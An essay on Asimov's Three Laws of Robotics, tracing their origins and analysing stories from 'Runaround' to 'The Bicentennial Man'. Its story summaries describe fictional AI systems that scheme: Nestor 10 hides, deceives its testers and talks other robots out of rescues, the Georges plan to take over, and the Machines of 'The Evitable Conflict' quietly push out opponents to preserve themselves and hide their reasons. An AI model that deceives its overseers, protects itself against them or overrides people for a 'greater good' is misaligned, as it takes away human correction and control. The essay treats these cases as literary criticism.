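# Robots That Cannot Harm Humans: Asimov's First Law in Fiction and the Stories That Took It Further

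## What are Asimov's Three Laws, and where did they come from?

The Three Laws of Robotics are a ranked set of rules for the robots in the fiction of Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), an American science fiction writer. They forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and allow it to protect itself only when doing so conflicts with neither duty. Asimov first set out all three together in "Runaround", a 1942 short story. Other writers soon gave their robots the same inability to do harm. Some used it to ask whether a robot that cannot help loving someone really loves, or what people owe to a mind they have built to be unable to refuse.

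### Wording and ranking

The First Law has two clauses with quite different requirements. Under the injury clause, a robot "may not injure a human being". Under the inaction clause, it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". A robot bound only by the injury clause could watch a swimmer drown, since it did not push her in. The inaction clause requires it to go in after her. Even a switched-off robot satisfies the injury clause, but the inaction clause requires a robot to act whenever anyone within reach is in danger.

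Under the Second Law, as worded in the SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, a robot "must obey orders given it by human beings" unless they "would conflict with the First Law". Under the Third Law, it "must protect its own existence" as long as this "does not conflict with the First or Second Law". These exceptions rank the laws. A robot will refuse an order to strike someone because the First Law outranks the Second, but it will obey an order to fetch a wrench from a furnace, even if the heat would destroy it, because the Second outranks the Third.

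Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article for computing professionals, drew out some less obvious consequences of the laws. Nobody can make a robot an accomplice to murder or suicide. A robot cannot defend itself if doing so would injure its attacker. It apparently must also obey a human who orders it to dismantle itself or not to resist being dismantled, unless its loss would harm a person.

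### The positronic brain

Asimov's robots think with a "positronic brain". The name comes from the positron, the antimatter counterpart of the electron, which was a recent discovery when he began writing robot stories in 1939. He said little about how the brain worked beyond that it was made of an alloy of platinum and iridium. In *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, the novelist Greg Bear says the word sounds cool and takes it as a label for very advanced circuitry.

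The plots depend on the laws being built into this brain. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics* quotes the magazine text of "Runaround", where a character speaks of rules "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain". In the robot, the laws are mathematical structures on which its whole mind rests, and the English sentences are only a human paraphrase of them. Asimov's stories vary in how essential the laws are to the brain. In the early ones they are careful safety engineering, which a foolish manufacturer could alter. In later ones no workable brain can do without them, and a roboticist in the novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954) estimates that developing the theory afresh would take a century.

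The laws are a built-in constraint, a limit that the makers put into the robot's mind and that it cannot decide to set aside. A person who has sworn never to hit anyone, by contrast, has to choose to keep her oath each time, and she might choose otherwise. Clarke cites the psychologist Neil Frude, who pointed out that people can break the laws of a country, while the circuitry of Asimov's robots physically prevents them from breaking theirs. Nobody can tell this difference from conduct alone. In Asimov's "Evidence" (1946), a rival accuses a politician of being a robot, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that if the man keeps the laws, he may be a robot or may simply be a very good man.

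The constraint can wrong a robot only if the robot has moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs both the neighbour and the dog, but kicking the neighbour's bicycle wrongs only the neighbour, because a bicycle has no moral standing. The Three Laws don't settle whether a robot is more like the dog or the bicycle. They set out the duties robots have to people, but no duties people have to robots.

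### From R.U.R. to "Robbie"

That uncertainty is as old as the word "robot", which comes from *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. The SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* traces the word to *robota*, the labour that serfs had to perform by law, and takes this as a sign that Čapek meant to comment on slavery, class and race. In a 1933 newspaper piece, translated in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, a painter. He recalled that he had thought of calling his artificial workers *laboři* but found it too literal, and that Josef muttered "Roboti" with a brush in his mouth.

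In the English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), a factory makes robots from a synthetic living substance, not metal. Its founder's nephew has removed whatever a worker does not need, such as the capacity to feel happy or play the piano. A visitor named Helena Glory says that her town council bought some robots, then changes "bought" to "engaged." The general manager, Domin, replies, "Robots are bought and sold." He also tells her that they have no soul. When she asks how he knows, he doesn't answer but asks whether she has ever seen what one looks like inside. Later, at Helena's wish, a scientist secretly makes a few hundred robots more human, and these lead a revolt that leaves one man alive on Earth.

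Asimov thought *R.U.R.* was a terribly bad play that would be immortal for the word "robot". He also thought its plot was a cliché. In a passage that Clarke quotes, he recalls that under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum the magazines had only one robot plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator", and that he soon tired of it. He wanted his own robots to be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

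Asimov's immediate model was a friendlier robot, Adam Link, who narrates his own life in stories by Eando Binder. The brothers Earl and Otto Binder shared that pen name, but Otto wrote the Adam Link stories alone. The first, "I, Robot", appeared in *Amazing Stories* in January 1939. The SF Encyclopedia's *Binder, Eando* describes the series as having the mood of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) explains that the police kill Adam's dog and jail Adam, and that the stories explicitly compare his treatment with the way people reacted to Frankenstein's creature. In "Adam Link's Vengeance" (1940), Adam reflects that a robot must never kill a human "of his own free will". This principle is close to the injury clause in content, but Adam reaches it by thinking, while Asimov's robots would have it built in.

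Asimov met the Binders on 3 May 1939, at a meeting of a science fiction club in Queens, New York. He admired their story "I, Robot" and three days later began writing "Robbie", his own story about a noble robot. Robbie looks after a small girl and snatches her from the path of a tractor, knocking the breath out of her. John W. Campbell, who edited the leading magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, rejected the story as too much like Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), which is about a robot wife. Frederik Pohl printed it in *Super Science Stories* in September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow". That version contained no laws of robotics.

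Asimov's robot stories were collected in 1950 as *I, Robot*, but accounts differ on why the book got that title. The SF Encyclopedia says Asimov chose it to acknowledge Binder's pioneering work, while Robohub says the publisher reused it against Asimov's wishes.

### Who framed the laws?

On 23 December 1940, Asimov, then twenty, discussed robots with Campbell. *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009) summarises the account in Asimov's autobiography. According to Asimov, Campbell made up the laws on the spot, counting them off on his fingers. Campbell said he had only summed up principles already present in Asimov's stories. Their friend Randall Garrett later suggested that the laws came from a symbiosis between the two men, and Asimov enthusiastically accepted the idea.

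Garrett was probably right, because the two accounts are compatible. The robot in "Robbie" already puts a child's safety first, and that idea was Asimov's. But the story lacks a short list of laws in order of priority, which lets a writer build a plot around a conflict between them. Asimov said that list came from Campbell.

Steve Carper, in Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics*, identifies another possible source, a farce by William P. McGivern in the June 1941 issue of *Fantastic Adventures*. Its inventors give their robot "three laws": be industrious, be efficient, be useful. Carper suggests that Campbell or Asimov may have noticed the story and gone from one law to three. But if Asimov remembered the date of his conversation with Campbell correctly, the laws were already six months old by then. McGivern's laws are also unranked and don't mention harm, so the farce could have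 supplied at most the number.

The laws appeared in print in stages. A character in "Liar!" (May 1941) recites a single "fundamental law", which forbids a robot to injure a human being under any conditions, even when "such injury is directly ordered by another human". This magazine wording, preserved in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, already ranks the ban on injury above obedience but lacks the clause about inaction. All three laws followed in "Runaround" in March 1942. Black Gate puts the First Law a month before "Liar!", in "Reason" (April 1941). The most likely explanation is that Asimov revised both "Reason" and "Robbie" for the 1950 book to acknowledge the laws, which makes the laws seem to have appeared earlier than they did.

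Asimov attributed the inaction clause to a poem. In "The Latest Decalogue", the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough rewrote the Ten Commandments for people who keep them only to the letter: "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". The couplet is satire, and Asimov wanted a law that left no room for that excuse. Judging by the wording in "Liar!", the clause may not have been in the laws Campbell listed in December 1940. This is weak evidence, though, because Asimov's characters quote the laws loosely, and a line in *The Caves of Steel* also omits the clause, twelve years after "Runaround".

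### Was there a fear of robots to answer?

Asimov presented the laws as a reply to a fear that he named the "Frankenstein complex" in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". In a 1976 conversation, later edited and published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), he said that he had written dozens of robot stories to show that nobody needs to have this fear.

The SF Encyclopedia finds little sign of the Frankenstein complex in the magazines of the time. In "Robots Return" (1938), spacefaring robots learn that humans made them and bear the disappointment nobly. Robots sacrifice themselves in "True Confession" (1940) and "Almost Human" (1941). "Farewell to the Master", published a month after "Robbie", presents its robot as superior to humans. The menacing robots in the same survey are mostly from older stories. A robot has designs on its inventor's daughter in "Automaton" (1931),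 and another conquers the world in "Rex" (1934), both published when Asimov was a boy.

The survey is selective. It names fewer than twenty magazine robot stories up to the middle of 1941, while Carper counts at least seventy. The artwork may also have been slower to change than the fiction, since Inside Science describes lurid drawings of robots turning on their creators. Human characters do fear robots throughout the Adam Link stories, though the reader is meant to deplore this as prejudice. Still, Asimov's account seems to describe what he grew up reading better than the market he sold to, where sympathetic robots were common by 1940. Asimov added a reason for their good behaviour. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he explained that he did not want a robot to be sympathetic just because it happened to be nice. His robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it", since they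 were built with safety standards like those of any other machine.

### The laws as rules for tools

Asimov later took this engineering view further and disclaimed most of the credit for the laws. He wrote that they were obvious and applied to every tool people use. A tool must be safe to use, so a screwdriver has a hilt. It must do its job unless that would endanger the user, so some circuits cut their own power when current leaks. It must also stay intact unless use or safety requires its destruction. EBSCO reports that he had made a similar point in 1964, arguing that people build safeguards into everything they make, from stairs to knives to steam engines.

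This account of history is generous to manufacturers. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer replies in *On Laws of Robotics* that the tobacco, car and nuclear industries all resisted safeguards imposed from outside, and that none accepted an absolute ban on harming people.

More seriously, the analogy with tools covers only half of the First Law. A knife is safe if it does not cut its user, and nobody expects it to help someone who is choking nearby. The inaction clause requires a robot to give that kind of help, so the robot must notice danger, foresee what will happen and judge what would prevent the harm. These are the abilities of a mind, and a robot with a mind makes the other two laws look different as well. The analogy treats a robot that takes itself apart on request like a fuse that melts to save a house, which loses nothing that matters to it. That assumes the robot has no moral standing,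 but if it does, it may lose a great deal.

Asimov himself did not hold to that assumption. In the 1976 conversation that Ingersoll edited, he said that once robots were intelligent enough to replace human beings, they should do so, since *Homo sapiens* has no divine right to the top position. He also thought that people would ideally live by the Three Laws. In "Evidence", Susan Calvin derives the laws from ordinary ethics, since decent people avoid hurting others, defer to proper authorities such as doctors and teachers, and take reasonable care of themselves. Asimov thus justified the same rules both as the specification of a good appliance and as the habits of a good person. Both justifications require the same conduct from a robot, but treating it as an appliance allows its owner to scrap it at will.

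## How does the ban on harm work in Asimov's stories?

In Asimov's stories, the pressure each of the Three Laws puts on a robot varies with the circumstances. A sharp order has more force than a casual one, and a grave danger more than a slight one. The higher laws usually press harder than the lower ones, but strong pressure from a lower law can match weak pressure from a higher one, so a robot does not always follow the highest law that applies.

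### Speedy at the selenium pool

Asimov (1942) introduces this mechanism in *Runaround* through a robot that malfunctions. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to inspect an abandoned mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. The photocell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their one modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not returned. Donovan tracks him by radio and finds that he is circling the pool. When the men ride out on two antique robots, Speedy staggers about, quotes Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

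Powell works out the cause. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law draws Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy's model costs as much as a battleship, so its manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law to protect it. Volcanic gas near the pool is releasing carbon monoxide, which corrodes the iron in a robot's body. The closer Speedy comes, the greater the danger and the harder the Third Law drives him back. He circles the pool at the distance where the two pressures are equal. The men's lives depend on the selenium, but Donovan remembers giving the order without mentioning this, so the First Law does not affect Speedy's behaviour.

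Asimov gives no figures, but invented ones make the balance easier to follow. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 20/d at distance d. At a distance of 10, the push is only 2, so he keeps walking. At a distance of 4, the push is 5, so he backs away. He stops where the two are equal, at d = 5. An order twice as forceful would have a strength of 8 and bring him twice as close, to d = 2.5. The formula overstates the danger right beside the pool, where it approaches infinity. In the story, an urgent enough order would presumably have got him there. If the Laws were strictly ranked, these strengths would not matter, because the Second Law outranks the Third and even a casual order would send Speedy straight into the gas.

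Donovan tries to dislodge Speedy by increasing the danger. The old robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind him, and the heat breaks the acid down into more carbon monoxide. Speedy retreats from it towards the men, then drifts back to his circle as the gas disperses. Powell realises that they "were only establishing new equilibriums". In the invented numbers, doubling the danger to 40/d moves the balance point out to d = 10, but only while the extra gas lasts.

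Clarke compares the stand-off to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. He suggests that a deadlocked robot might move a short distance at random and then reassess. This would save the donkey, because one bale would then be nearer and the donkey would go and eat it, but it would not free Speedy, who comes back whichever way he is moved.

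Powell decides to use a law other than the two that are in balance. He walks into the sunlight, in a suit that can withstand it for about twenty minutes, until he is too far out to get back without Speedy's help. Then he calls out that he is dying. The antique robot he rode responds first. It is built not to move without a rider, and Powell orders it to keep away, but it walks towards him anyway because he is in danger. Speedy hesitates and recites more verse, then comes to his senses and carries Powell into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he returns in forty-two minutes.

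Powell tells Donovan that the First Law overrides the lower laws, but when Donovan objects that Speedy is half crazy, Powell admits that he is taking a chance.

### When every option does harm

Speedy's drunkenness is the mild form of a more serious failure. Powell guesses that about half the paths in Speedy's brain are out of order. In the story "Escape!" from *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), Susan Calvin explains that the mildest dilemma disorders half of a robot's relays, while the worst burns out every path in its brain beyond repair.

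A robot can collapse completely when the First Law conflicts with itself. Speedy can hover at a safe distance while he fails to carry out his order, but a robot has no such middle course when speaking and staying silent would both hurt the same person. Calvin uses this dilemma to destroy the mind-reading robot of "Liar!", the first to collapse in this way.

In "Escape!" a rival company has wrecked its thinking machine by asking it to design an interstellar engine. Alfred Lanning, Calvin's colleague, suspects that the solution involved injury or death to human beings. He explains that this alone would have done no damage, because the machine would have treated the problem as insoluble. But if people also demand an answer urgently enough, the machine can neither give one nor refuse, and the conflict can wreck it. Lanning's explanation departs from a strict ranking of the Laws, under which urgency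 would make no difference because no order outweighs a human life.

Calvin's precautions follow from the same theory. Before the Brain, her own company's machine, receives the problem, she tells it that nobody will mind if the answer involves harm to people, or even death, and that in that case it should stop and hand back the sheet. This reduces the pressure on both sides of the dilemma. She also relies on the Brain's childlike personality to make it hesitate long enough to reject the dangerous material before it is affected.

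By the time of the novel *The Robots of Dawn*, such a collapse has a slang name, "roblock", short for robot-block. Clarke quotes a character who says that some contradiction can always be found to jam a brain, however subtle the brain is. But the engineers have found a partial remedy. When two courses of action would cause exactly equal misery, an advanced robot picks one unpredictably and then follows it without question. Sticking to the choice is as important as making it. If Speedy had chosen a direction at random but not stuck to it, he would have ended up back on his circle.

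These conflicts may also be unpleasant for the robot. In *The Naked Sun*, R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks human, explains that acting against one law in support of another overloads circuits in a robot's brain, which he likens to pain. He gives the example of the planet Solaria, where each robot has a single job and a person can cause this overload by forcefully ordering a robot to let a human do its work. In the later novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Daneel adds that he finds it very unpleasant when a decision takes him too long, and that he can imagine being without the laws only as feeling that way permanently.

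Daneel's comparison with pain is some evidence that robots suffer, because he is describing his own kind of mind and, in the second passage, his own experience. It does not establish that they do, since overloaded circuits could work without any feeling. If he is right, the mechanism that protects people from robots works partly by hurting the robots, and an owner who insisted on doing the washing-up out of kindness could hurt one.

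### A robot with half the First Law

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the First Law interferes with work at Hyper Base, a military research station. Physicists there sometimes work briefly in gamma radiation, which is safe for them for half an hour but destroys positronic brains. Whenever a physicist enters the radiation, the nearest robot rushes in after him and either drags him out, stopping the work, or collapses before reaching him. The staff argue that the men are in no danger, but the robots answer that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out also fail, because the inaction clause outranks obedience. The government therefore has the manufacturer build a few robots with a weakened First Law that contains only the injury clause.

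Calvin learns of this only when one of them, Nestor 10, goes missing, and she is appalled. She tells her colleague Peter Bogert that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick and strong enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, gravity would be causing the harm. The robot could then change its mind and stand by, because its modified First Law would not require it to act.

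Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", and the loophole is indeed narrow. The robot has to decide to let the weight land after releasing it, because if it had intended this from the start, letting go would count as injuring someone and the injury clause would stop it. Still, the example shows that the inaction clause requires robots to keep their own earlier actions from causing harm, as well as to rescue people from other dangers.

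Calvin worries more about why a robot would want to use the loophole. She believes that all normal life resents domination, especially by inferiors, and that robots are physically and to some extent mentally superior to people. She thinks only the First Law keeps them slavish. Nestor 10 was also provoked when a tired physicist, Gerald Black, swore at it and told it to go and lose itself. It obeyed by hiding among sixty-two unmodified robots of the same model, and now all sixty-three deny being the one that worked at the base. Bogert sees this only as obedience, since Black had the authority to command the robot and did so very forcefully. Calvin thinks that the order and the robot's resentment now both drive it to stay hidden, and that it increasingly needs to outwit the people who insulted it.

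Calvin tests the robots by dropping a weight towards a seated man and having a force beam knock it aside at the last moment. The unmodified robots have to leap forward every time, even once they know that the man is safe. Nestor 10 doesn't have to, but he leaps too, and just as fast. Calvin then puts electric cables in the way and tells the robots that touching the cables means death. She expects sixty-two robots to run to their destruction and one to stay seated, but none of them moves. They explain that a robot that died on the way would save nobody and could not help anyone later. One of them had suggested this the night before, but they can't recall which one.

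Nestor 10 must be the one who, by talking to the sixty-two intact robots, in effect switched off their inaction clause. It argued that the rescue was hopeless, whereas the staff of Hyper Base had tried and failed to talk robots out of rescues by arguing that the man was in no danger. The inaction clause cannot require the impossible, so how much it requires of a robot depends on what the robot thinks is possible.

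For her last attempt, Calvin prevents the robots from talking to one another and takes the place of the person in danger. She has Bogert warn each robot that deadly gamma rays will lie between it and her, but Black uses harmless infrared instead. The unmodified robots can detect radiation but not identify it, so they believe the warning and stay where they are. Nestor 10 has learned to tell the types apart at the base. He recognises the infrared, assumes that the others will too, and starts forward so as not to stand out. When Calvin calls him over, he seizes her, and Black brings him down with a burst of real gamma rays. Calvin says afterwards that he was trying to attack her but that what remained of the First Law was still holding him back. On her account, the injury clause still had some force without the inaction clause, though Black was right not to rely on it.

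### What a robot knows, and whom it counts as human

Even an intact First Law has gaps, because a robot can avoid only the harm it knows about. Elijah Baley, the detective in *The Naked Sun*, points out that the usual wording leaves out this limit. He says the law, properly stated, forbids a robot to do anything that "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, or to knowingly let one come to harm. A robot will put a poisonous powder in someone's food if it doesn't know what the powder is.

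Baley sees that a murderer could divide the work among several robots. One robot might prepare an insecticide, another might leave the flask in a kitchen, and a third, mistaking the contents for water, might fill a glass. Each robot's task looks harmless, and none of them sees the whole plan. Clarke's conclusion that nobody can make a robot an accomplice to murder therefore holds only for robots that understand what they are taking part in.

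The same gap would allow robots to wage war. Baley imagines a spaceship with a positronic brain and no crew or life support. Even with its First Law working perfectly, such a ship could naturally assume that every other ship was also uncrewed and destroy them all without knowing that anyone was aboard.

People can manipulate a robot's definition of "human" just as they can manipulate the facts it is given. In *Robots and Empire*, the Solarians have built robots that recognise only those with a Solarian accent as human, so these robots can attack anybody else. In the children's novel *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, a master from a society of uniformly tall people persuades his robot that a much shorter man isn't human, and the robot nearly kills the man. None of these robots breaks the First Law, because it forbids harm only to human beings and somebody else has told the robots who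 counts as human.

In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", robots change the definition of humanity themselves. The story begins with a reasonable question, quoted by Clarke, about whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent person who doesn't understand the consequences of the order. The robots conclude that they should obey those who are "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order, and that they should "disregard shape and form" when judging this. Two of them, George Nine and George Ten, apply this test to each other. They conclude that a consistent definition of humanity doesn't require a living body and that they are the only true humans on Earth, and they wait for the day when they can take over.

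The Solarians deliberately corrupted their robots' definition of a human, whereas the Georges reached their own definition without any tampering. A designer who wants robots to ignore foolish orders has to let them judge people, and any standard based on intelligence and knowledge will eventually favour a superior machine. Asimov had devised the laws to avoid writing about robots that turn on their makers, but here he used them to produce that kind of story.

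### From a human being to humanity

Asimov's robots also came to apply the First Law to the human race as a whole. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, four Machines plan the world's economy. The system is supposed to be free of error, yet workers in Tientsin are temporarily out of work, a Mexican canal is late and a Spanish mercury mine is failing. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines, is sabotaging the system by ignoring the Machines' instructions. He plans to outlaw the group.

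Calvin tells him that disobeying a Machine is useless. The Machine would account for an executive's habit of disobedience and adjust its next instructions so that his deviation produced the right result. She concludes that the Machines are causing the small failures deliberately. They work for everyone, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity. Few things would harm humanity more than losing the Machines, so they protect themselves by easing their enemies out of important posts.

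This argument overturns the ranking of the laws. Self-preservation comes last for an ordinary robot, but a robot that believes humanity depends on it can defend itself under the First Law. Asimov keeps the harm small. The owner of a failed factory becomes an engineer at a competing plant, and Calvin says that a Machine may harm a person only "minimally, and that only to save a greater number". Byerley calls the prospect horrible, while Calvin wonders whether it might be wonderful. (Jack Williamson had already imagined protective machines with much less restraint in "With Folded Hands".)

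Calvin admits that she is guessing, and her theory is hard to test. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine about one of the errors, it replied that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin takes this as a sign that the Machine knows the reason and is sparing human pride. But a Machine that lacked the data might have given the same reply, and if the Machines are hiding their purpose for humanity's good, none of their answers could prove her wrong.

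*Robots and Empire* made the new duty a separate law. Daneel and a telepathic robot, R. Giskard Reventlov, sense a catastrophe approaching, but the First Law requires them to protect individuals. Read strictly, it would make a robot protect one person even if the whole species died as a result. The Solarian robots show that designers can change the laws by changing a definition, so Daneel and Giskard begin to wonder whether robots might modify them too. The thought causes such conflict that the robot speaking cannot finish the word. Daneel eventually formulates the Zeroth Law, so called because lower-numbered laws take precedence. Under this law, which overrides the First, a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm.

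In *The Caves of Steel*, Baley reflects bitterly that a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can prove that the harm is for that person's ultimate good. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation changed this to the good of humanity in general, which anticipated the Zeroth Law almost thirty years before Asimov wrote it.

A human roboticist in *Robots and Empire* objects to the Zeroth Law at once. She argues that you can see whether you have injured a particular person, but asks, "Can you point to humanity?" The reply is that a telepath might detect the combined hum of all human minds and so be able to point to humanity. This answers only part of the objection, because the telepath might learn from the hum that humanity exists without learning whether a particular policy would leave it better or worse off in a thousand years.

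Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law anyway, and the conflict with the First Law destroys his brain. He had reached the Zeroth Law by reasoning, but the First Law was built into him. He could override it safely only if he were sure that the harm he was permitting served humanity, and he cannot be sure. Before his brain fails, he passes his telepathic powers to Daneel, who adapts himself over thousands of years to obey the new law. Yet in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), when a man asks how he decides what injures humanity, Daneel concedes that the Zeroth Law was an answer only in theory: "In practice, we could never decide." One can estimate an injury to a person, who is a concrete object, but not to humanity, which is an abstraction.

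Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls the Zeroth Law "essentially a doomsday clause" because it lets robots excuse local atrocities in the name of the greater good. But Asimov's robots were weighing some people against others well before 1985. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a human roboticist explains that robots would take too long if they had to judge people's worth, "So we go by numbers." This rule is crude, but a robot can count three people in danger against one. The Zeroth Law requires a calculation that Daneel still cannot do after thousands of years. Giskard's uncertainty did not work as a safeguard, since his doubts destroyed him only after he had made his choice.

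## Did Asimov treat his robots as slaves or as persons?

In most of Asimov's stories the robots live as slaves do, since people own them and they must obey any human's orders. Many of them also have the feelings and intelligence of persons. Before "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), Asimov seldom asked whether this makes it wrong to own them and force them to obey.

### Masters, bosses and slave complexes

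The language of slavery appears as early as "Runaround". The antique robots that Powell and Donovan ride across Mercury say "Yes, Master". One of the men explains that the makers built "healthy slave complexes" into them because the public at the time thought robots were dangerous. Speedy, the modern robot, calls the men "boss", and his name comes from pronouncing his serial number, SPD 13.

Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, takes such passages as hints that Asimov thought of robotics as an allegory of slavery. Blum also cites "Galley Slave" (1957), whose title is a pun on printers' galleys and the ships that slaves rowed. A professor sues the manufacturer of a proofreading robot, Easy, claiming that it altered his book and ruined his reputation. He had made the changes himself and ordered Easy to keep quiet. Easy stands up in court to take the blame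 and save the professor, who thinks the robot is about to expose him and blurts out the truth.

Blum mainly argues that the Three Laws sustain a society that keeps robots, just as slave laws in Britain's American colonies sustained slavery by confining slaves to their place. Even the Third Law, which seems to protect robots, lets a robot preserve itself only while this suits the humans around it.

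The Three Laws resemble slave laws in purpose but not in method. Slave laws threatened punishment because slaves could disobey or run away. The Three Laws are built into the robots, so no overseer is needed. In this respect an ordinary robot is less free than a slave, who could wait for a chance to escape if he hated his master. Nestor 10, the resentful robot of "Little Lost Robot", gets such a chance only because engineers have removed part of his First Law.

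Blum concludes that slavery is logically impossible. A master needs a servant who can understand an order, notice obstacles and work out how to deal with them, and Blum thinks anyone with these abilities is unfit to be a slave. This conclusion is too strong, because real slaves had these abilities and their masters kept them enslaved anyway. His argument does show that the masters were inconsistent, since they relied on their slaves' judgement while denying them any say.

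Asimov might have rejected the allegory. *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (Googe, 2017) quotes his remark that his robots worked in fiction because they were "machines not metaphors". He is probably right about the early stories, since one engineer's phrase about some obsolete machines is weak evidence of a sustained allegory. But the robots can be slaves without representing any slaves in history, because if Speedy has moral standing, the company that built him owns someone, whatever Asimov intended.

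### Susan Calvin's very good man

"Evidence" (1946) contains the best case for seeing the laws as something better than a slave code. Stephen Byerley is running for mayor when a rival accuses him of being a robot. Calvin argues that a man who keeps the Three Laws may just be a very good man. A heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley does, the voters conclude that he is human, and he wins. Calvin later remarks that a robot could have hit the heckler if the heckler was a robot too. She would not mind if Byerley were a robot, because she thinks a robot that cannot harm people would make an excellent ruler.

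Her argument works well for the First Law. She says a good person loves others as himself and risks his life to save them, and a robot does this more reliably than most people.

Calvin's comparison between a robot and a good person fails for the Second Law. Her good person defers to "proper authority", while a robot must obey anyone. If a stranger tells a good person to crawl across the street on his knees, he will refuse, even though crawling would harm nobody else, and nobody will think less of him. A robot would have to crawl, because it can refuse an order only to prevent harm to a human being, not to avoid its own humiliation or destruction. A man who lived by the Second Law would strike his neighbours as servile. Byerley's opponent could have tested whether he was a robot by giving him a few silly orders, although a robot's maker might have told it beforehand to ignore them.

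Blum raises a different objection, that Calvin's comparison holds only if the good person is autonomous, because only a free being can try to live by the three rules. This is disputable, since some people are so kind that they could not bring themselves to hurt anyone, and we usually admire them for it. The problem with the Second Law is harder to answer because it does not depend on any theory of free will, as even someone who cannot help being kind can refuse a stranger's order.

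### Andrew Martin buys his freedom

Thirty years later, in "The Bicentennial Man," Asimov had strangers give a robot such an order. He wrote the story for an anthology celebrating two hundred years of the United States, but the anthology fell through and his was the only story finished for it.

Andrew is a household robot who belongs to Gerald Martin, whom he calls Sir. The pathways in his brain are less precise than the makers intended, which makes him creative. He carves wood, and he tells Sir that he enjoys it and that it makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily. Sir consults a lawyer and lets Andrew save money from his carpentry, which Andrew spends on repairs and improvements to his body. When Sir is old, Andrew offers to buy his freedom with his savings.

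Sir is outraged. His daughter, whom Andrew calls Little Miss, tells him that Andrew only wants people to call him free. The matter goes to court, where an attorney argues that the word "freedom" means nothing when applied to a robot. Little Miss tells the court that freeing Andrew "would give him everything and cost us nothing". The judge asks Andrew why he wants to be free. He replies, "Would you wish to be a slave, your honor?" He admits he might do no more as a free robot than he does already, but says he would do it with greater joy. The judge rules that nobody may refuse freedom to an object that wants it and has a mind "advanced enough to grasp the concept".

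The ruling leaves Andrew bound by the Three Laws, and Sir doubts that a robot under those laws can be free. Andrew answers by asking whether humans aren't bound by their laws too. This is a weak answer because humans, unlike Andrew, can break their laws.

Andrew finds out how little his freedom protects him after he begins to wear clothes and sets out alone for the library. He gets lost, and two young men stop him and order him to take himself apart. He knows that this will destroy him, but he must obey because the Second Law outranks the Third. The men also point out that he has no owner. Ownership would have protected him better, since an owner could have ordered him not to obey or demanded payment for the damage. Little Miss's son George arrives in time and threatens to order Andrew to attack the men, who run away. George is bluffing, because the First Law would have stopped Andrew, but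 the men are too afraid of robots to think of that.

George, a lawyer, campaigns for a law to protect robots. He argues that any human being has a fearsome power over any robot, because a robot's duty to obey overrides its duty to protect itself. If robots have three laws that protect people, he says, people could have one or two that protect robots. The resulting law forbids people to give orders that would harm a robot, but Andrew still cannot refuse such orders. If the two men came back and told him to take himself apart, the police could arrest them afterwards, but he would still have to start unscrewing his arm.

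Andrew then writes a history of robots from a robot's point of view. With help from George's son Paul, he persuades the manufacturer to give him a body that looks human, and he designs artificial organs for it. Andrew embarrasses the company, which has stopped making robots with brains as flexible as his and plans to build one vast brain to control several billion bodies. His success therefore makes it less likely that another robot will follow him.

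He now wants the law to recognise him as a human being. Chee Li-Hsing, a politician who chairs a committee on science and technology, helps him as long as it does not endanger her career. Andrew eventually decides that the real obstacle is his brain, which never dies. He says people do not mind a machine that lasts for ever but could not bear an immortal human being, because they can endure their own deaths only if everybody dies.

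Andrew therefore arranges an operation that will make his brain fail. The robot surgeon refuses, because it cannot harm a human being, until Andrew tells it that he is a robot. He also has to justify the operation under the Third Law, which requires a robot to preserve itself. He says he had to choose between the death of his body and the death of his aspirations, and that letting his aspirations die would have been the greater death and the real violation of the law. On his two-hundredth birthday the World President declares him a "Bicentennial Man". He dies soon afterwards, and his last thought is of Little Miss.

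The judge and the public apply different tests to Andrew. The judge asks whether he has a mind that understands freedom and wants it, and Andrew passes while he still has a metal body. The public asks whether he will die, a test based on how people feel about their own deaths rather than on his mind or conduct. Andrew thinks being recognized as human is worth dying for, but no human being ever had to accept death in exchange for that recognition.

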